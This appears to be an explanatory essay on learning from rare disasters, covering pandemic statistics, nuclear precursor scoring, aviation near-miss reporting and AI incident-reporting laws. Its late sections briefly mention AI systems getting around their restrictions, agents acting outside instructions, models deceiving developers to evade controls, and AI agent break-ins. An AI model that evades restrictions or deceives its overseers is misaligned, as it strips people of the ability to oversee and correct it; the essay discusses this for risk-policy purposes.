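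After ten quiet years the ratio is only 1.1. An official who began by giving the defence an even chance of working should now give it about 52.5 percent. After 80 years the ratio is 2.2, which raises the figure to 69 percent. To reach 20 to 1, or about 95 percent, takes 300 years. The upper bounds in this table are exact, so for short periods they fall a little below the rule of three:

| Years without a pandemic | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Likelihood ratio, 1 percent against 2 percent |
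| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.6 |
| 80 | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |

Even 300 years is optimistic, because it assumes that no pandemic happens in that time. At 1 percent a year, the chance of 300 years without a pandemic is 5 percent. A ministry with a working defence should expect about three, and each would halve the ratio, since a pandemic is twice as likely in any year if the defence has failed. Allowing for this, the ratio would take nearly 1,000 years on average to reach 20 to 1, with about ten pandemics along the way. Even if the defence were perfect and reduced the rate to zero, reaching 20 to 1 against the 2 percent alternative would take 150 years.

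Countries also can't learn much faster by pooling their records. Frontier Economics could compare British payment firms because each had its own customers and frauds. A pandemic crosses borders, so the world gets roughly one trial a year, however many countries keep records. Countries can compare how well they coped with the same pandemic, but only after it has reached them.

### When the largest disaster dominates

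A defence might also save lives by making pandemics smaller. To judge whether it did, officials need to know how many people would have died without it, and past pandemics are a poor guide because their death tolls vary so much.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The largest epidemic accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total of about 350 million deaths. By contrast, no single car accident or fall from a ladder can make up much of the total harm from such accidents. Fraud against individuals also rarely causes extreme losses, since nearly all refundable British claims fall below the refund limit. Computer intrusions fall somewhere in between, because a worm like WannaCry can hit many organisations at once.

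A quantity has a heavy tail, or fat tail, when very large values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Cirillo and Taleb describe one kind, a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a given death toll falls by a fixed proportion each time the toll doubles. They estimate that it falls by only about a third, at least among the largest epidemics. An epidemic that has killed ten million people would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of going on to kill twenty million.

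With a tail that heavy, the average has no finite value. The average of the recorded cases jumps whenever a new record arrives, whereas in most data it settles down as cases accumulate and the largest case becomes a smaller part of the total. Cirillo and Taleb point out that deaths can't really have an infinite average, because no disease can kill more people than exist. So they mathematically stretched the scale to move the limit of 7.7 billion people out to infinity, fitted the tail on that scale, and converted the result back to real deaths.

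The corrected expected toll for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people is 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million for those in the record. Across all 72 epidemics, the corrected average is 7 million instead of 4.9 million. The past average is too low because the worst epidemic so far is probably not the worst possible. The correction is uncertain because it rests on about 25 epidemics above the threshold, and the estimate of how heavy the tail is has a standard error of about a third. Randomly changing each recorded toll by up to 20 percent didn't alter the conclusion, but this test doesn't account for epidemics that nobody recorded.

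Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, replied that the data do not settle the matter. He found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same epidemics about as well. This distribution has a long tail but a finite average. Corral also complained that the historical record is incomplete and uneven. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, offer some support for the heavier tail. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them, and measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. A power law fitted the more intense epidemics well, and randomly changing the figures by up to 50 percent made little difference. But Corral's complaint about the historical record applies to their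 data too.

Settling this dispute would do little to help a ministry, because an average can be almost useless even when it is finite. If epidemic death tolls followed a log-normal distribution with the median and average that Cirillo and Taleb report, it would take more than 16,000 epidemics for the standard error of the average to fall to half the average. Corral accepts that the risk under a log-normal distribution could still be "enormous".

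Suppose a ministry introduces a defence that halves the deaths in any pandemic, and then compares the next pandemic with the last one. If the tolls follow a power law like the one Cirillo and Taleb estimate, the next pandemic will still kill more people about one time in three, compared with one time in two if the defence were useless. Even after two pandemics, the ministry would have learned very little about whether the defence works.

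Cirillo and Taleb conclude, more hopefully, that the few extreme cases contain most of the useful information. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), a follow-up by Taleb and others, repeats this and criticises researchers who gave a single forecast for COVID-19. Extreme cases can help estimate the size of a danger, and Dutch engineers have used the statistics of extremes to decide how high to build dykes. But the engineers already knew that a higher dyke holds back more water, whereas a ministry that knows how bad pandemics can get still has to find out which defences work.

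### Rates that change

All the calculations so far assume a constant rate, but Marani and colleagues found that the number of natural epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should have occurred about once every 91 years at the rate at that time, but only about once every 400 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019. A conventional model with a constant rate gives 235 years, which is wrong for both periods. Some of the variation reflects changes in how people monitored and recorded disease, though Marani and colleagues think this mainly affects the earlier records.

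The rate may also rise again. Environmental change has made it easier for diseases to pass from animals to people. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval between 1918-like epidemics would fall from 400 years to 127. They expect such a change to take decades.

AI could change the rate of deliberate attacks faster than that, because the cost of matching an older model falls so quickly. Nobody has measured how AI affects the rate of engineered pandemics, and AI could lower it by helping defenders. But if a new capability had made attacks easier two years ago, only the two years since would be direct evidence about the new rate. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3/2, or 150 percent a year, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. The exact calculation gives 78 percent a year.

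Two quiet years would also be weak evidence about whether the capability had changed the risk. If the yearly risk was 1 percent before and might now be 10 percent, two quiet years would be only 1.2 times as likely at the old rate as at the new one. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take more than 30 quiet years, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

When harms are frequent, people can observe changes in their rate. Defenders could see that attackers were exploiting software flaws sooner, for example, because there were many flaws to count. Marani and colleagues estimate a changing rate for great epidemics in a similar way, by counting epidemics of all sizes in each period and assuming that the proportion of very intense ones stays the same. Applying this method to engineered pandemics would require a good count of smaller biological attacks and a reason to think that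 large ones would increase in proportion to them.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Some researchers think the historical record of disasters that could kill everyone is biased as well as short, because if one had happened, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who use Earth's history to estimate the danger will therefore underestimate it.

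The paper's simplest model concerns a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans would survive only one time in ten. If 1,000 planets like Earth each went through such a period, about 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 planets with people on them, of which only 50, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. Anyone there who took 9 percent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

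If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, an estimate of P based on the historical record is too low by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should put no confidence in such estimates for a disaster nobody could survive. They apply this mainly to natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Among engineered pandemics, only the most extreme would raise the problem, as with Bostrom's argument about trial and error.

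Evidence from beyond Earth can help. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's path, and the number of these asteroids doesn't depend on what has happened on Earth. Craters on the Moon might also help, although Ćirković and colleagues note that too few of them have precise dates.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover a past disaster that had wiped out all life. But he denies that this biases estimates from the historical record in the way that studying only firms that avoided bankruptcy creates survivorship bias. Rose (2024) opened an online discussion of the paper under the same title, in which a commenter named Trammell illustrates the objection with a comparison to rain.

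Suppose the chance of extinction in each period is either 50 percent or zero, and someone starts out thinking these equally likely. After surviving one period, they should lower the probability of the dangerous case from one-half to one-third. They should make the same update after one dry day if they started out thinking it equally likely that a place has a 50 percent chance of rain each day or none. The calculation is the same even though people can observe rain and can't observe their own extinction.

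On this view, Ćirković and colleagues identify a real mistake but explain it incorrectly. If an event has never happened, its past frequency is zero, and anyone who uses zero as its probability will be too low, whether the event is a catastrophe or rain. The remedy is to start with a reasonable estimate and lower it as time passes without the event. In the volcano example, people who ask how likely it is that their own planet had an eruption are right to answer 9 percent. They make an error only if they use that figure to forecast the next eruption.

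Another commenter in Rose's discussion, Finnveden, found that a small effect can return if there are many inhabited planets, but only under a contested assumption about how people should reason about their place among all observers. He doubts any large effect is real. Trammell replied that even the small effect comes from a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, in which people infer how long humanity will last from how early they seem to have been born.

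Thomas's objection looks stronger, and it matters a lot for natural dangers. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If their survival counts as ordinary evidence, the rule of three puts the rate of natural extinction below about 1 in 100,000 a year. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, that figure means nothing. The dispute matters much less for extinction by an engineered pathogen, because people have had the necessary technology for only a few decades, and so short a record would offer little reassurance on either view.

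### Counting steps instead of whole disasters

These calculations count only whole disasters, but most disasters require several things to go wrong, and people may be able to study those separately. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers, and each fails independently one time in ten. All three would fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, so anyone who counted only successful attacks would learn very slowly. But 1,000 tests of a single barrier would produce about 100 failures. Halving that barrier's failure rate would reduce this to about 50, and would also halve the chance of the whole attack succeeding. Nuclear engineers study partial failures in a similar way, which they call precursor analysis.

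Epstein's *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* gives some evidence that large failures often have smaller counterparts. PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of each step in a possible accident. Epstein reports that his colleague Herb Hecht found that, once engineers had fixed the common faults in well-tested software, the remaining serious failures tended to come from unusual combinations of conditions. All the software that failed under three rare conditions also failed under two, though perhaps less severely. Three-quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under just one. Epstein believes the same is true of chemical plants and nuclear stations, but he gives no comparable figures for them.

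Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead. In the example with three barriers, suppose that in one attempt in 100 the attacker has help from an insider who can open all of them. Successful attacks would then be about eleven times as common, and most would involve the insider. Tests of each barrier against outsiders would still show a failure rate of one in ten, and halving the failure rate of one barrier would reduce the total risk by less than 5 percent. Epstein distrusts the final numbers in large risk models partly because analysts concentrate on the faults they already know. He thinks the main benefit comes from building the model, since that is when someone might ask whether one person can open all three barriers.

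## Learning from near misses

A year without a crash is weak evidence that an airline is safe, just as years without a pandemic are weak evidence that the risk of one is low. But if two of the airline's aircraft came within seconds of colliding on a runway that year, the airline can learn from the near miss even though nobody was hurt.

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when they have little history. One strategy they describe is to study a single event in much more detail. A crash is one data point in a count of crashes, but investigators can learn separately from how the crew talked to each other, how mechanics kept records and how controllers directed traffic. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends this to airlines because accidents have become uncommon, and "learning only from rare events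 means that learning only occurs rarely".

The other strategy is to simulate experience by working out what else could have happened. March and colleagues treat the actual outcome as one draw from the many outcomes the same situation might have produced. Two aircraft that miss each other by fifty feet would have collided if one had been slightly later. Such close encounters sometimes end in a collision, and they are much more common than collisions, so there are more of them to count.

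A near miss supports two opposite lessons. A pilot who swerves in time has shown that aircraft can get dangerously close, and also that pilots can avoid a collision. Which lesson is right depends on how often these encounters end badly. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues in *Warning, or False Alarm?* that safety professionals treat near misses as warnings because they already know, at least roughly, how often that happens, while most other people do not.

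How much a near miss should raise an estimate of risk depends on what is already known about how often near misses end in disaster. Suppose an airport has gone 100 months without a collision, and an engineer knows from other airports that one in ten close encounters ends in a collision. If she starts out treating every rate of encounters as equally likely, she should estimate the risk of a collision at 0.1 percent a month if the airport has had no encounters, and at 0.9 percent if it has had eight, all harmless. A newcomer who doesn't know what share of encounters end in a collision, and treats every share as equally likely too, would estimate 0.5 percent with no encounters and 0.9 percent with eight. For him, each harmless encounter is evidence that encounters are common but also that they rarely end in a collision, and the two effects nearly cancel. His estimate would never pass 1 percent,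 however many harmless encounters he heard about, while the engineer's would keep rising.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent more than forty years estimating that share for nuclear reactors. In 1978 a committee reviewing the government's main study of reactor risk recommended applying the study's methods to actual events at plants. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year showed the need for this. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the incident, and eighteen months later they made much the same mistake with the same kind of valve.

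The NRC responded with the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts find and score precursors.

Plant owners must report certain failures to the NRC, which reviews about 100 to 200 reports a year. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory screen out roughly 85 percent of these as minor. For the rest, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant, the kind used in probabilistic risk assessment, to match what happened. If a pump broke, for instance, they mark it as broken and leave every other part with its usual chance of failing. They then use the model to calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

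When an event that could start an accident occurs, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the probability that it would lead to core damage (the conditional core damage probability). When a safety system was out of order but nothing happened that required it, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the estimated probability or increase is at least one in a million. If it is at least one in a thousand, it counts as a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

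One significant precursor occurred in February 1996 at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina. A transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker that should have connected one of them to the plant's equipment failed to close, and operators needed two hours and 25 minutes to close it. Nothing melted, but analysts put the chance of core damage at one in 500.

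Very few events score that high. Between 1969 and 2005 analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by an American advocacy group that follows reactor safety, gives the number that passed each threshold:

| Estimated chance of core damage | Events above this level |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
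| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

### From scores to an accident rate

Analysts can also use the scores to estimate how often core damage should be expected. An ordinary count gives every event a value of one if the core melted and zero if it didn't, so a safe record adds up to nothing. The precursor method gives each event its probability instead. If the scores are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, and the plants have operated for T reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), the estimate is:

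Core damage frequency ≈ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / T

Suppose a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years with no core damage but eleven precursors, ten scoring 0.0001 each and one scoring 0.01. The scores total 0.011, which gives a rate of 0.000011 per reactor-year, or about one core damage event in 91,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, using only the absence of core damage, could rule out only rates above 0.003 per reactor-year, which is about 270 times higher. The extra information comes from the plant model, which draws on thousands of tests and failures of individual pumps, valves and generators.

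The NRC's first study, covering 1969 to 1979, estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 0.0017 to 0.0045 per reactor-year. Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama contributed heavily to this estimate. In a letter, the NRC (1983) called the study controversial because the figure was so high, and described a detailed review by a nuclear industry team.

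Later estimates are much lower. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) finds that the American rate of core damage fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island, to below 0.0001 per reactor-year. It credits changes to equipment and the lessons of the accident. Counting only real accidents would not have shown this fall, because there have been too few. The paper counts five core damage accidents at commercial plants worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, three of them at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That averages 0.00033 per reactor-year, but the true rate could plausibly be three times lower or higher.

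### Objections to the estimate

The estimate can depend almost entirely on one event. In the example with eleven precursors, the event that scored 0.01 makes up 91 percent of the total. If analysts had scored it 0.001, the estimated frequency would have dropped from 0.000011 to 0.000002. Another 1,000 reactor-years at equally safe plants might easily, by chance, have included no such event or three of them, making the estimate 0.000001 or 0.000031. Real data are nearly as lopsided. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in the ten years from 2015, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

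Adding up the scores can also count the same danger twice. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its only emergency generator is out of order 1 percent of the time, and the core melts if both happen together. The true rate is one meltdown in 1,000 years. Over that period there would be about 100 power cuts, each with a score of 0.01, which add up to one. But inspectors would also find that the generator had been out of order for ten of those years, and the chance of a power cut during those faults adds another one. The total is two, double the right answer. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the plain sum with three other estimators on American data from 1990 to 1993 to see how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice.

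Actual accidents are also hard to score. Analysts gave Three Mile Island a score of one because the core melted. Wheatley and colleagues object that the valve that stuck open might have closed, so the same starting point would not always have led to a meltdown. They add that the accident could also have been worse, and suggest also scoring events by the chance of a large radiation release.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Analysts can score an event only if their model includes the way it could have become an accident, and Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had missed 30 percent of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Most of the NRC's models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. Models can also omit a single cause of several failures, like the insider who could open all three barriers.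 In 2011 the same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and the neighbouring Fukushima Daini. Daini kept one of its four outside power lines, so its staff were able to keep control, but Daiichi lost power and three of its reactors melted down.

Pooling the reactors may also be a mistake. A thousand reactor-years usually covers many plants of different designs and ages, so the average may be wrong for every one of them. Wheatley and colleagues reply that most reactors have much in common, and that they want only a rough figure for the whole industry. They also take the agreement between their estimates and the plants' own risk models as support for those models, but this support is fairly weak because the scores came from models of the same type.

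Precursors are probably more useful for finding weak parts than for estimating the overall accident rate. The NRC recorded 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, matching the programme's highest three-year total. That is a good reason to inspect generators, whatever the true chance of a meltdown. The NRC also found no rising trend in precursors overall, and concluded that plant owners are managing risk effectively. But with only 74 precursors in ten years, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate increase.

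### Getting people to report

Nuclear plants have to report many of their failures. In aviation, the two pilots who caused a near miss may be the only people who know about it, and they have good reasons to keep quiet.

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance and chart and so descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United had encouraged its crews to report such incidents and warned its own pilots about this one, but the warning never reached TWA.

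The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a national reporting system the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power over them. The system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, and NASA removes the names before sharing them. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and pilots who meet certain conditions keep their licences even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

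*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that the system has received more than two million reports and uncovered hazards that no other source had shown. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. Fear of punishment matters in medicine too. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a lawsuit.

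But the number of voluntary reports, like the number of fraud complaints, can rise just because more people come forward, so it doesn't measure how common a problem is. Calculating a rate requires a record of every encounter, including those where nothing went wrong. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study that did this with one month of surveillance data from four airports. No two aircraft collided while taxiing, but at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 encounters, or about once in 18,600.

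Copying ASRS has proved difficult. American rail regulators set up a confidential system for close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in hospitals may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. But most of the nurses interviewed for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* said they never reported near misses to their unit as a whole. Some shared them on the messaging app WeChat, which alerted colleagues but left no easily searchable record.

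### When a near miss looks like a success

Even when people know about a near miss, they may draw the wrong lesson. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a manager running an unmanned spacecraft mission who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. The mission succeeded in one version and failed because of the flaw in another. In a third, the flaw caused a serious problem, but the spacecraft's position happened to save the mission.

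The manager made the same decisions in all three cases, so the near miss differed from the failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure, so an organisation that judges people this way will promote someone for being lucky.

In further experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who heard that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to take the risk than those who heard nothing about earlier storms. Dillon and Tinsley found that the more willing participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Lowering it could have been reasonable, because surviving several storms can be evidence that storms are less dangerous than people thought. The rovers were imaginary,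 and people may be more careful with a real one.

The way a near miss is described can change its effect on later decisions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but this complacency went away when the description made it clear that disaster had almost happened. The second description seems mainly to have restored normal caution, since those who read it were not much more careful than people who had heard of no near miss. This is a reason to doubt that a close call will frighten an institution into action.

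The pattern found in the experiments also appears in real companies. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with its own record at other times to control for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. The near misses were not randomly assigned, so something else may explain part of the result.

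Investigators can correct for this by recording why nothing worse happened. In statistics on near midair collisions published by the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, an incident is "critical" if the aircraft avoided each other by chance and "potential" if a pilot had to act to prevent a probable collision. If an airline has ten critical incidents, the label makes it hard to mistake its luck for success.

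### Nuclear weapons and hidden incidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons, where the authorities had every reason to learn from mistakes. He compared two theories. The more optimistic one is that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if it prioritises safety, builds in backups and learns from errors. The other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed after the Three Mile Island accident, is that complicated and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups can make this worse.

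Sagan found a good deal of evidence for the second theory, including a case in which an alarm meant to protect military bases from sabotage created a danger of its own. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them before they left the ground.

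Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came into view, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, in November 1979, test data was still not kept apart from real warnings, and a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on the screens of the main American warning centre.

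Sagan gives several reasons for such failures to learn. Incidents were often ambiguous, because each false alarm ended safely and officials could cite this as proof that the safeguards worked. Military units that reported their own mistakes risked blame, so some hid incidents or explained them away. Secrecy also kept units from hearing about each other's errors. Pilots have far less to fear when they report to ASRS, which protects the person reporting and shares the lessons with everyone else.

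His cases are good evidence that the armed forces missed chances to learn. They are weaker evidence about how close the world came to nuclear war, because he searched the archives for near misses, and nobody knows how many alarms were handled correctly or how likely each false alarm was to lead to a launch. An optimist can also point out that in several decades no accident caused a nuclear explosion or a war.

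### What AI and biosecurity would need

To score near misses as the NRC does, people working on AI or engineered pandemics would need an agreed model of the steps to catastrophe. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order catches a customer trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. The score for this event would be the chance of a pandemic if the company had missed it. Estimating that requires knowing how likely the customer was to obtain the other parts, assemble a working virus, grow enough of it and release it effectively. If two experts disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of completing those later steps, their scores will differ by the same factor. They would not know what share of such attempts cause a pandemic.

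They would also need a count of exposure, which for reactors is the years of operation. If an AI developer reports that its systems got around their restrictions twelve times, the rate is 0.12 percent in 10,000 runs but 0.0012 percent in a million. A DNA company would have to record all its orders, not only the suspicious ones. Exposure is harder to pool in AI because a developer may replace a model within months, while a reactor may run for decades with much the same design.

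Deliberate attacks are even harder to score because an attacker, unlike a failing pump, may study the emergency procedures and choose the worst moment to act. Attackers also hide their failed attempts, so defenders may learn about only the careless ones. The NRC's programme is the best-developed system for learning from near misses, but its analysts do not evaluate security-related reports, so it offers no precedent for scoring an attempted biological attack.

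It is a better model for accidents with AI systems, such as an agent acting outside its instructions. Developers control these systems and can keep complete logs, which would give them both the near misses and the exposure. They could then rank the faults by how many safeguards remained, even if nobody could credibly estimate the chance of catastrophe. Detailed study of a single case could also help with engineered pandemics, by showing a DNA company which check had nearly let an order through.

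### What AI companies have to report

Learning from near misses requires companies to report events in which nobody was harmed, but most compulsory reporting in other industries covers only serious harm. Wei and Heim recommend letting employees, users and outsiders report near misses too, usually through a voluntary system without penalties. They count an AI event as an incident if it caused or could have caused harm, but lawmakers have generally chosen narrower definitions.

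Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a "serious incident" to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner in the most severe cases. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A failure that a last safeguard stopped would not normally count. An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so serious-incident reports may be slow to arrive.

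California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers at least one important type of near miss. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents count only if they cause actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 caused no deaths or injuries, so they would not obviously qualify unless they involved this sort of deception.

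New York's legislature first passed a broader rule. Its RAISE Act of June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report events such as model theft, a critical safeguard failure or behaviour no user had asked for, if the event was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This would have covered many near misses. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's but kept the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect in January 2027.

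The wording of these definitions affects what companies disclose. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted stolen data from reporting rules if it was encrypted. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A phrase like "materially greater risk" gives an AI developer at least as much discretion, because the developer is the first to judge whether it applies, and must do so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

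A confidential system modelled on ASRS could collect the cases that these laws miss, but Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions helped run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI developers have almost no unions. Harm from a general-purpose model may also appear in a hospital, a bank or a school, where nobody thinks to report it to an AI agency.

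Near misses in biosecurity are also harder to share safely. An airline that explains how its pilots nearly hit a mountain makes other pilots safer, but a detailed account of how someone nearly obtained a pathogen could help the next person who tries. Officials would have to limit who saw the reports, and might then fail to warn the DNA company that most needed to know, just as TWA was not warned.

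## Whether small attacks and outbreaks prepare for large ones

Near misses in biosecurity are hard to count and risky to share, but the world has also had many disease outbreaks and a few small biological attacks, which did harm. A health ministry might learn from these small incidents as a bank learns from scams. That can work only if small incidents and catastrophes share causes, because otherwise the ministry could remove the causes of small incidents and leave a catastrophe just as likely. The defences that stop small incidents must also help against catastrophes.

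### Heinrich's triangle

Safety engineers have argued about whether minor and major accidents share causes since Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. From about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, and he drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. He also claimed that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. If so, a factory that prevents the frequent accidents at the bottom will also prevent some of the rare ones at the top.

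Heinrich's data have disappeared, so nobody can check his ratio. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) collects later estimates, which differ widely. British figures published in 1994, for example, give 48 accidents without injury for each reportable injury in food manufacture and 3,569 in construction. The exact ratio matters less than whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones and found that the fatal ones were of different types and had different contributing factors. But a study of British railways found much the same causes at every level of severity.

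Counts of small accidents can also mislead. In RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), which covers US construction workers, the states with few reported injuries and many deaths tended to have lower wages, weaker unions and smaller payments to injured workers. Workers there may have reported fewer of their injuries, whereas deaths are hard to leave out of the statistics. If so, Heinrich could still be right about causes, but a low count of small incidents might be a bad sign.

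The largest test of the triangle is Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional incident without injury raised them by 8 percent. But large mines have more incidents of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and the other types of incident, the increases shrank to 37 percent and 2 percent, and ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths.

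Incidents in which nobody got hurt predicted deaths better than ordinary injuries did. Yorio and Moore tentatively suggest that this is because the harmless incidents had more in common with fatal ones. About three-quarters of the harmless incidents were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone. Ordinary injuries, such as sprained wrists, are a much poorer guide to the risk of a roof fall.

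BP confused the two kinds of incident at its Texas City refinery. In March 2005 operators there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP had been reducing staff injuries, and a review panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker said the company "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its industrial processes were safe too, CBS News reported. A safety advisory from the US Department of Energy (2007) adds that BP tracked some more relevant measures but did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that flammable vapour had escaped from similar vents at the refinery at least eight times in the previous decade.

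Small incidents are therefore most useful when they involve the same hazard as the feared catastrophe. For a pandemic, the best candidates are outbreaks of related viruses.

### SARS, MERS and COVID-19

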